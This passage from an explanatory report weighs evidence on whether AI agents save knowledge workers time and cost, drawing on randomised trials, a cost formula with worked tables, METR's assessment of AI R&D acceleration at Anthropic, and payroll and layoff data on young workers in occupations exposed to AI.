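C can also include the agent's price, converted to hours by dividing it by the hourly cost of the person's time. At Latent Space's figure of $6 an hour for GPT-6 Astra, an eight-hour run costs $48, or about one hour of the analyst's time. That raises the expected total from 3.24 hours to 4.20. Running a team of 50 such agents for one hour instead would bring the total to 9.24 hours, more than writing the report by hand would take.

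An agent's attempt costs money even when it fails. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reviews benchmark studies in which failed attempts cost more than successful ones because agents kept rereading files and retrying.

Most failed reports don't need a complete rewrite. If the analyst can repair one in two hours, the expected total falls from 3.24 hours to 2.16, excluding the agent's price. With L at 400 hours, it falls only from 10.44 to 9.36, because faster repairs don't reduce the loss from mistakes that nobody finds.

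The analyst could also send a failed report back to the agent. If the second attempt again has an 80% chance of success, one retry cuts the expected time to 2.38 hours. If the agent always fails on that kind of report, the retry raises the expected time to 4.00 hours, since the analyst has to check another bad report and may miss the fault this time. GPT-6 Astra tended to solve each APEX-Agents task either every time or never, which suggests that plain retries will often be wasted. Specific comments from the analyst should work better.

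### METR's trials with programmers

Few employers know their own p, V and m. A randomised trial doesn't need them, because it measures how long people take with and without AI, including time spent on checking, repairs and abandoned attempts. It usually leaves out L, the harm from a missed mistake, because that harm appears later.

The best-known trial tested an earlier generation of tools. Between February and June 2025, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers work on their own projects and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reports that they took 19% longer with AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had forecast that AI would make them 20% to 24% faster, according to *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026), a review of AI in software engineering.

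Other early experiments had found gains. The same review cites a laboratory trial in which developers finished a small JavaScript task 55.8% faster, and field experiments in which 4,867 developers completed 26% more tasks, with the largest gains among the less experienced. The formula may explain why the results differed so much. Someone who knows a project well can make a change quickly, so H is small, but they still have to read everything the AI wrote. A newcomer would take longer to make the same change, so H is larger and the AI can save more time.

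METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took 4% less, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to how long either group took.

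METR considers even these estimates unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks that gain most from AI were dropping out. More developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off more people. METR thinks the true gain was likely larger than the raw figures.

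Timing the work had become difficult too. Some developers worked on something else while an agent ran, so they couldn't easily say how long a task had taken them. Some left tasks unfinished when they were assigned to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others wrote better documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other, so the same amount of time didn't always produce equal work.

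Developers also told METR that they chose different kinds of tasks when they had agents, which affects what counts as a saving. If an agent takes ten minutes to build a dashboard that would have taken eight hours, but nobody would have spent eight hours on it, the company hasn't saved a day's work. In a later survey of AI users, METR (2026) asked separately about speed (the difference in how long tasks take) and value (what the respondent's team or leadership would find valuable).

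### Does a better model save more time?

Few developers now want to work without AI, so METR tried comparing two models instead of comparing work with and without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to use Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that further trains an existing AI model. People with Fable 5 reached the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

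Giving everyone the same task prevents people from holding back the tasks best suited to AI. But the pilot covers only one task, which is unusually suitable because participants can check a faster script by running and timing it. V is therefore close to zero, as it rarely would be for a quarterly report. The pilot also had no group without AI, so 1.8 is the gain from a better model, not the total gain from using AI.

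A natural experiment with Fable 5 found no clear benefit in everyday programming. US export controls made the model unavailable from June 12 to July 1, 2026, so its users had to switch to weaker models, the strongest of which was Opus 4.8. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026), by Yining Hua of Harvard, compares these users with developers who had never used Fable 5, measuring how often each group's proposed code changes were merged into a project.

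*A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (Pipeline Mag, 2026), an AI-written summary, reports results for 297 affected developers and 8,908 others. Access to Fable 5 raised the share of changes merged within seven days by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, but the interval ran from −1.4 to +4.3, so it may have had no effect. Five other model upgrades during 2026 also made no clear difference.

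Both findings can be right. Hua suggests that the older model could already do the tasks people gave it, in which case a stronger one would add little. Opus 4.8 is also newer than the model in METR's pilot. The merge rate doesn't measure time, so Fable 5 could have saved its users hours without changing the rate. It is also a weak check on quality, because developers merged about 95% of the changes themselves.

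Starting to use an agent seems to matter more than upgrading one. Pipeline Mag also describes a Microsoft study of an early 2026 rollout. Programmers who adopted coding agents merged about 24% more changes than they otherwise would have. That gain is useful, but it is far from replacing most of their work.

### A trial with designers and product managers

There is less evidence from outside software. In *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?*, Stewart, Anise and colleagues (2026) tested Figma Make, which edits designs and builds prototypes from written requests. They studied 50 product designers and 50 product managers, and gave half of each group access to the tool. The researchers all work for Figma, which sells the tool, but an outside firm recruited the participants and ran the sessions.

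Every participant did the same three tasks on a social media app: converting a screen to dark mode, adding an item to a menu, and making a comments panel open when a user clicked an icon. A moderator stopped the clock only after confirming that the design matched a reference picture, so the times include fixing the tool's mistakes.

Among participants who finished, those with Figma Make took about 20% less time. Most of the saving came from the product managers, who were faster on the simpler jobs. The designers had no statistically significant saving overall and saved time only on the most complex job, the comment panel. A designer can add a menu item in moments, so a tool can save little time on a job like that.

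The 20% figure may be too favourable because it covers only people who finished. If the tool led some users to give up, the figure leaves out the time they lost, although an employer would still pay for it. The reference picture also made checking easier than in ordinary design work, where a client may not know what the result should look like.

Stewart and colleagues cite a similar pattern in customer service. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that AI help raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15%, with most of the gain coming from newer and less skilled workers.

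Experience with agents matters as well as experience in the job. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) followed engineers at a company through two days of work with an agent. They did worse than earlier, more controlled tests had suggested, partly because they were new to agents. By the second day, the agent-assisted code was closer in quality and readability to code written without AI, but the gap in correctness mostly remained. The agent helped most when the engineers could specify exactly what they wanted and only had the code left to write.

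### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The largest reported gains come from inside an AI company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's development of new models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use.

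METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main estimate, based on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, is 1.9 times, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It also found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself.

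Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. It said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing material includes the analysis of what might slow progress. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. METR took no payment from Anthropic and was free to disclose that redactions had affected its evidence, but the public figures still rely heavily on METR's judgement.

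AI can also multiply researchers' effective labour by more than it speeds up research, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as people. If the two matter equally, research output grows with the square root of effective labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks software research must be running two to three times as fast to explain the overall acceleration. On that assumption, researchers must be working four to nine times as fast. Allowing for ideas that get harder to find, Cotra arrives at roughly ten times, close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

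The result depends heavily on assuming equal importance. The same acceleration would need only 2.7 to 4.8 times the labour if labour had an exponent of 0.7 instead of 0.5, but 10 to 39 times if the exponent were 0.3. The staff's own estimates aren't enough to resolve this, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was helping them when it was slowing them down.

Output figures have a similar weakness. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as many lines of code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the increase would still imply more than a doubling of researchers' output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

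### An engineer for six dollars an hour?

Practitioners often compare an agent's running cost directly with a wage. Latent Space puts GPT-6 Astra at $6 an hour, based on about 33 tokens a second at up to $50 per million tokens. The testers describe its work as what a junior AI engineer would do, such as watching experiments, finding faults in them and running them again. They argue that a company could hire someone for $200 to $1,000 a day, or pay $100 for two days of Astra's work.

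The hourly calculation appears to count only the tokens the model writes. At the software company JetBrains, Agarwal and colleagues found that the median call to a coding agent sends about 400 times as many tokens as it receives, because the software running the agent keeps resending the session's history. The tokens sent cost less than the tokens received, but they still add to the bill. OpenAI also gave the testers generous usage limits.

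Spending on AI varies widely and predicts output poorly. Agarwal and colleagues followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks. In weeks when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits (saved changes to a project). Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, heavy users spent 39 to 240 times as much as light ones. Some of that spending went on analysis and planning, which commits don't record. At another company that Agarwal and colleagues cite, a mandate to double the number of merged changes succeeded, but spending on AI rose at least twentyfold, and spending per change rose nearly tenfold.

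A fairer comparison uses Latent Space's numbers in the formula. The example is a two-day task that would take a person 16 hours at $50 an hour, or $800. The assumptions are that checking takes two hours, the check misses 10% of failures, and each missed failure adds 40 hours of work. The success rates are the shares of tasks that agents at OpenAI completed without help, which were 79% for watching training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

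| | Watching training runs | Code that runs finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's price | $100 | $100 |
| Checking | $100 | $100 |
| Redoing failures that the check catches | $151 | $540 |
| Losses from missed failures | $42 | $150 |
| Expected cost | $393 | $890 |

Using the agent halves the cost of the first kind of work, although the total is four times the agent's own price. For the second kind, using the agent costs more than having the engineer do the work alone, and the agent's price would have to fall to $10 just to break even. That could change if the engineer corrected the agent's failed attempts in less time than it takes to start again.

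## Have agents displaced knowledge workers so far?

Agents haven't displaced enough knowledge workers to show up in national employment figures. But employers have hired fewer young people in the occupations most exposed to AI. In a large American payroll study, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in those occupations was 19% lower in June 2026 than it would have been if it had kept pace with other occupations. Part of that gap opened before agents were in general use, so they can't have caused all of it.

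### What would count as evidence

If agents had displaced knowledge workers, employment or hours would have fallen in occupations where AI can do much of the work, by more than other causes explain. To test this, economists rate each occupation's exposure to AI, usually by how many of its tasks a language model could do or speed up, and then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations. A high rating doesn't mean that any employer uses agents for the work.

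The other causes are hard to separate out because they affected many of the same office jobs at about the same time. The US central bank began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Remote work made it easier to send jobs abroad and harder to train beginners. Coding agents did not spread until 2025, and Microsoft and OpenAI launched their main office agents in mid-2026, so a fall in hiring in 2023 could be due to chatbots but hardly to agents.

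Employers can also use less labour for a kind of work without dismissing anyone, by leaving vacancies unfilled or moving people to other tasks. Dismissals show up in layoff counts and unemployment claims, but unfilled vacancies show up only as lower hiring, which mostly hurts people looking for a first job. Moving people to other tasks in the same job doesn't change employment figures.

### Young workers in exposed jobs

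The most discussed evidence comes from ADP, which runs the payroll for many American companies. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms and divided occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 workers of that age at the start, the most exposed occupations had 89 at the end, 19% fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the rest. The same calculation gave a shortfall of 15% in July 2025.

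Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable shortfall. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth grew by about 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample.

The gap arose mostly because employers hired less. Young workers in jobs exposed to AI became less likely to leave or lose them, whereas a wave of layoffs would have had the opposite effect. Base pay hardly changed with exposure, although the data exclude bonuses and stock awards.

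The strongest hint that AI is involved is that young workers lost ground in occupations where people mostly hand tasks over to Claude, but not in those where people mostly work on tasks with it. In the second group, employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. The grouping is based on Anthropic's classification of conversations with Claude.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also tested other explanations for the gap of about 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed fifths. Adjusting for sensitivity to interest rates doesn't change the gap. Excluding computer occupations or technology firms makes little difference, so earlier over-hiring in the technology industry can't be the main cause. The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do remotely, so outsourcing and remote work are unlikely to explain all of it.

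Education is a bigger problem, because adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, to about 9 points. If AI mainly replaces knowledge that universities teach, this adjustment removes part of AI's effect. If something else has hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, 9 points is closer to AI's true effect. The data aren't enough to tell which is true, because hardly any occupations with many graduates have low exposure to AI.

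Young people in exposed jobs gained ground early in the pandemic and had lost it again by November 2022. The gap then kept widening for more than three years, including after interest rates had begun to fall. A simple return to normal would have stopped once the earlier gains were gone, so a temporary shock is a less plausible explanation, though this doesn't prove that AI was responsible.

### Why other studies find so little

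Some researchers using other records find similar declines. *You're (not) Hired* (2026), by the Census Bureau economist Lee Tucker, uses government records that link workers to employers and compares industries in each state. *Graduating Into Disruption* (2026), by Orr, Tucker and Warren, rates college majors by the jobs their graduates usually took before ChatGPT, so that later changes in hiring don't affect the rating. The Census Bureau published its version of the paper in September 2026.

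Studies of unemployment mostly find no clear effect of AI. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) examined June to August 2026, when a new class enters the labour market, and also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't actively looking. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), compares unemployment by exposure to AI. Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) use the state's unemployment insurance claims in *California AI-Unemployment Tracker (CAIT)*.

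The Budget Lab at Yale tracks the mix of occupations across the economy. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains that if AI is automating the most at-risk jobs at scale, the share of people working in them should fall. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports the lab's October update.

| Source | Whom it covers | Result |
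|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Ages 22 to 25, exposed occupations | Employment 19% short of keeping pace |
| *You’re (not) Hired* | Ages 22 to 24, most exposed industries | Employment down 12% over ten quarters |
| *Graduating into Disruption* | New graduates in the most exposed majors | Initial employment down 5 points, earnings down 13% |
| Fairlie and Wu | Graduates aged 22 to 25 | No significant rise in unemployment in summer 2026 |
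| SIEPR | All ages | Unemployment since 2022 up 0.77 points in the most exposed jobs, 0.85 in the least |
| Hyman and colleagues | All claimants in California | No statewide surge, but increases among exposed graduates and in the Bay Area |
| EconoTimes, on the Yale lab | All workers | No link between AI use and employment or unemployment |

Much of the disagreement arises because the affected group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than 10% of the ADP sample, and 57% of them were in the two most exposed fifths in 2022. Even if AI had caused the whole 19% shortfall, it would amount to little more than 1% of the jobs in the sample, which a study of the entire workforce could easily miss.

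The studies also measure different outcomes. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. The results for college majors fit this explanation, since graduates' move into lower-paying sectors accounts for part of their 13% fall in earnings. But the Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that young graduates were more likely in 2017 than they are now to be in jobs that don't require a degree, so their weak prospects can have causes other than AI.

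The ADP sample may exaggerate the gap. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth fell behind the least exposed by 13.2 points in the ADP data, but by only 2.2 points in a large national survey, which is within the margin of error. ADP's clients in the sample are larger than typical employers. *No Widespread Displacement* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the study by the same researchers, adds that the difference between the two sources arises mainly in education, health care and public administration, and partly reflects revised survey weights. Government records show the same general pattern by age and industry, so the gap is probably real but smaller nationally than 19%.

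The timing of the decline in young people's employment suggests that AI is not the only cause. Tucker finds that hiring of young people fell immediately after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot that often made things up. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline in young people's employment. According to SIEPR, the ADP analysis with further controls shows no notable decline until 2024, when an effect from AI is more plausible.

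Evidence from other countries also points to an effect on hiring. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI* that since late 2022, permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI than in others. Fewer contracts have ended too, and a comparison with other firms suggests that intensive use of AI has had little effect on how many people firms employ.

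A workforce can become more senior without losing junior jobs. In *How Does AI Change Labor Demand?*, Chandar and Klein Teeselink (2026) studied 154 million employment records from 41 countries. When a multinational adopted AI, the junior share of the workforce at its foreign branches fell compared with similar branches of other companies, mainly because its branches employed more senior people.

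### Where people use agents most

Displacement should appear first in software, since programmers adopted agents earliest. Employment in coding-heavy occupations has grown more slowly but is still growing, according to SIEPR, and postings for software developers rose faster than postings for other occupations in the year to July 2026. Employment has fallen among young developers but has held steady or grown among older ones. This could be because agents now do the small, well-described fixes that companies once gave to beginners, or because companies stopped training people after the boom.

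Technology shows some signs of dismissals too. Claims from exposed workers in the San Francisco Bay Area rose sharply after ChatGPT's release and were still high in May 2026. By September, however, claims from exposed occupations across California were falling, by 4% or 9% on a three-month average, depending on how Hyman and colleagues measured exposure.

Customer service has a similar age pattern. Employment of young representatives has dropped since 2022, while older representatives have fared much better. An agent that handles refunds and password resets leaves human representatives with the harder cases, which suit experienced staff. It also takes away the easy cases that new staff used to learn from.

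Demand for freelance writing and design fell earlier and further. In *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025), Demirci, Hannane and Zhu compared job posts on a large freelance platform before and after ChatGPT's release. Within eight months, posts for writing and coding had fallen by 21% relative to posts for work that depends on manual skills. Image generators reduced posts for image creation by 17%.

Clients can stop ordering from a freelancer without paying severance or explaining themselves, which may be why the effect came so fast. Most of the employment studies don't capture this effect, because freelancers aren't on a payroll and usually can't claim unemployment insurance. Clients had probably begun using chatbots to write short texts themselves. The posts disappeared in 2023, too early for agents to be responsible. Even in October 2025, the best agent produced acceptable work on only 2.5% of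 the projects in the Remote Labor Index.

Translators have faced automation longest. *Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American regions by how much people used Google Translate. Translator employment grew more slowly where use was higher, and the researchers estimate that the US would otherwise have added about 28,000 more translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. The occupation still grew, so the number of people in a trade can rise for more than a decade while a machine takes over a large part of its work.

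### What layoff announcements can show

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and the reasons they give. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article from the Chinese financial news site 中财网, reports that the firm counted 142,393 cuts that employers attributed to AI between January and November 2026, or 21% of the total and 160% more than a year earlier. Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November alone, more than 16 times as many as in October.

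The series jumped sixteenfold in a month because it depends on a few large announcements. It also counts plans, some of which run for years. Blumenfeld (2026) notes in *Challenger Report* that Procter & Gamble intends to cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Many of those jobs are in factories and warehouses, so even if machines take them over, that would be little evidence about office agents.

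Total announced job cuts fell by 41% in the same period, but this doesn't show that AI is harmless. More than half of the decline came from government, where cuts dropped by 92% from roughly 300,000. Cuts in technology rose by 16%.

Employers give their own reasons for layoffs, and a company that hired too many people or is losing customers may prefer to tell investors that it is becoming more efficient. Some companies also cut staff to pay for AI equipment, so AI is a cause of those layoffs even though no agent takes over the work. In October, Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reported advice from Challenger and the data company Lightcast that a plan to cut jobs because of AI must specify the work it changes. Few layoff announcements include that detail.

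Challenger's count could also be too low, because it leaves out unannounced cuts and vacancies that employers never fill. In a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers in summer 2026, described in SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026), about 3% believed they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9% credited AI with a promotion. Three percent of some 160 million workers is nearly five million people, while Challenger has counted 214,218 cuts attributed to AI over the same years. But the 3% is fewer than 40 respondents, and they may be wrong about why they lost their jobs.

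Employers report smaller effects from AI in surveys than in their public announcements. SIEPR reports that only 5% of firms in a Census Bureau survey saw any effect of AI on employment, and that those firms were split evenly between adding and cutting staff. In a survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, 80% of executives said that AI hadn't yet changed their headcount or productivity.

The official jobs figures are also inconclusive. US employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). One month's total can't show whether AI or a slowing economy caused the losses.

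### Two employers that changed course

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its customer-service chats in its first month. Klarna said this equalled the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025, its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person.

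Klarna only partly reversed its move to AI customer service, since it kept the assistant. The software took over many routine chats, but Klarna found that it still needed people for the others. Most of its customer-service staff worked for outside contractors, so any fall in their number wouldn't appear in Klarna's own headcount, which shrank mainly because the company stopped replacing people who left.

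Commonwealth Bank of Australia's attempt to replace staff with a voice bot is a clearer failure. In July 2025 the bank announced it would cut 45 customer-service jobs, saying the bot had reduced the number of calls. The staff union said calls were increasing and the bank was offering overtime to cope. In August the bank withdrew the cuts, apologised, and conceded that it hadn't properly assessed whether it needed the jobs.

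Both companies had figures on how many enquiries the software handled but still misjudged how much human work was left. Outsiders have even less information when a company announces that AI will replace part of its staff.

### What informed people expect

Forecasters disagree about AI's future effect on jobs far more than economists disagree about its effect over the past few years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20%. According to Fairlie and Wu, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he had expected more displacement by now than has occurred.

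Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects companies with very few people, or none, to take over parts of the economy. These companies could displace workers by taking business from older firms, even if no employer replaced its staff with agents. Clark accepts that people will find new tasks that AI can't do, but bets that AI will learn those tasks faster than people can invent them.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year, he had thought superintelligence was at least the better part of a decade away. A major reason for the change is AI's rapid progress in mathematics during 2026. The argument is weaker for much office work, which a computer can't check the way it can check a proof.

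In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published two weeks later, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself until it surpasses every human expert, would happen before 2029. Erdil had argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025) that automating AI researchers would speed up AI research less than many people expect, because the research also depends on computing power. He also argued that most jobs require abilities that have improved more slowly than reasoning, such as carrying out long plans in unfamiliar situations.

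Patel's dates are for what AI will be able to do, and the effects on employment could come years later. SIEPR points out that companies invested heavily in computers in the 1980s, but the economic returns became visible only in the late 1990s, after companies had retrained workers and reorganised. Agents may spread faster because they run on computers that offices already own. If they do, the shortfall among 22- to 25-year-olds should soon extend to older workers, and dismissals should rise, in addition to the fall in hiring. Neither the extension to older workers nor the rise in dismissals had appeared in the payroll data by June 2026.
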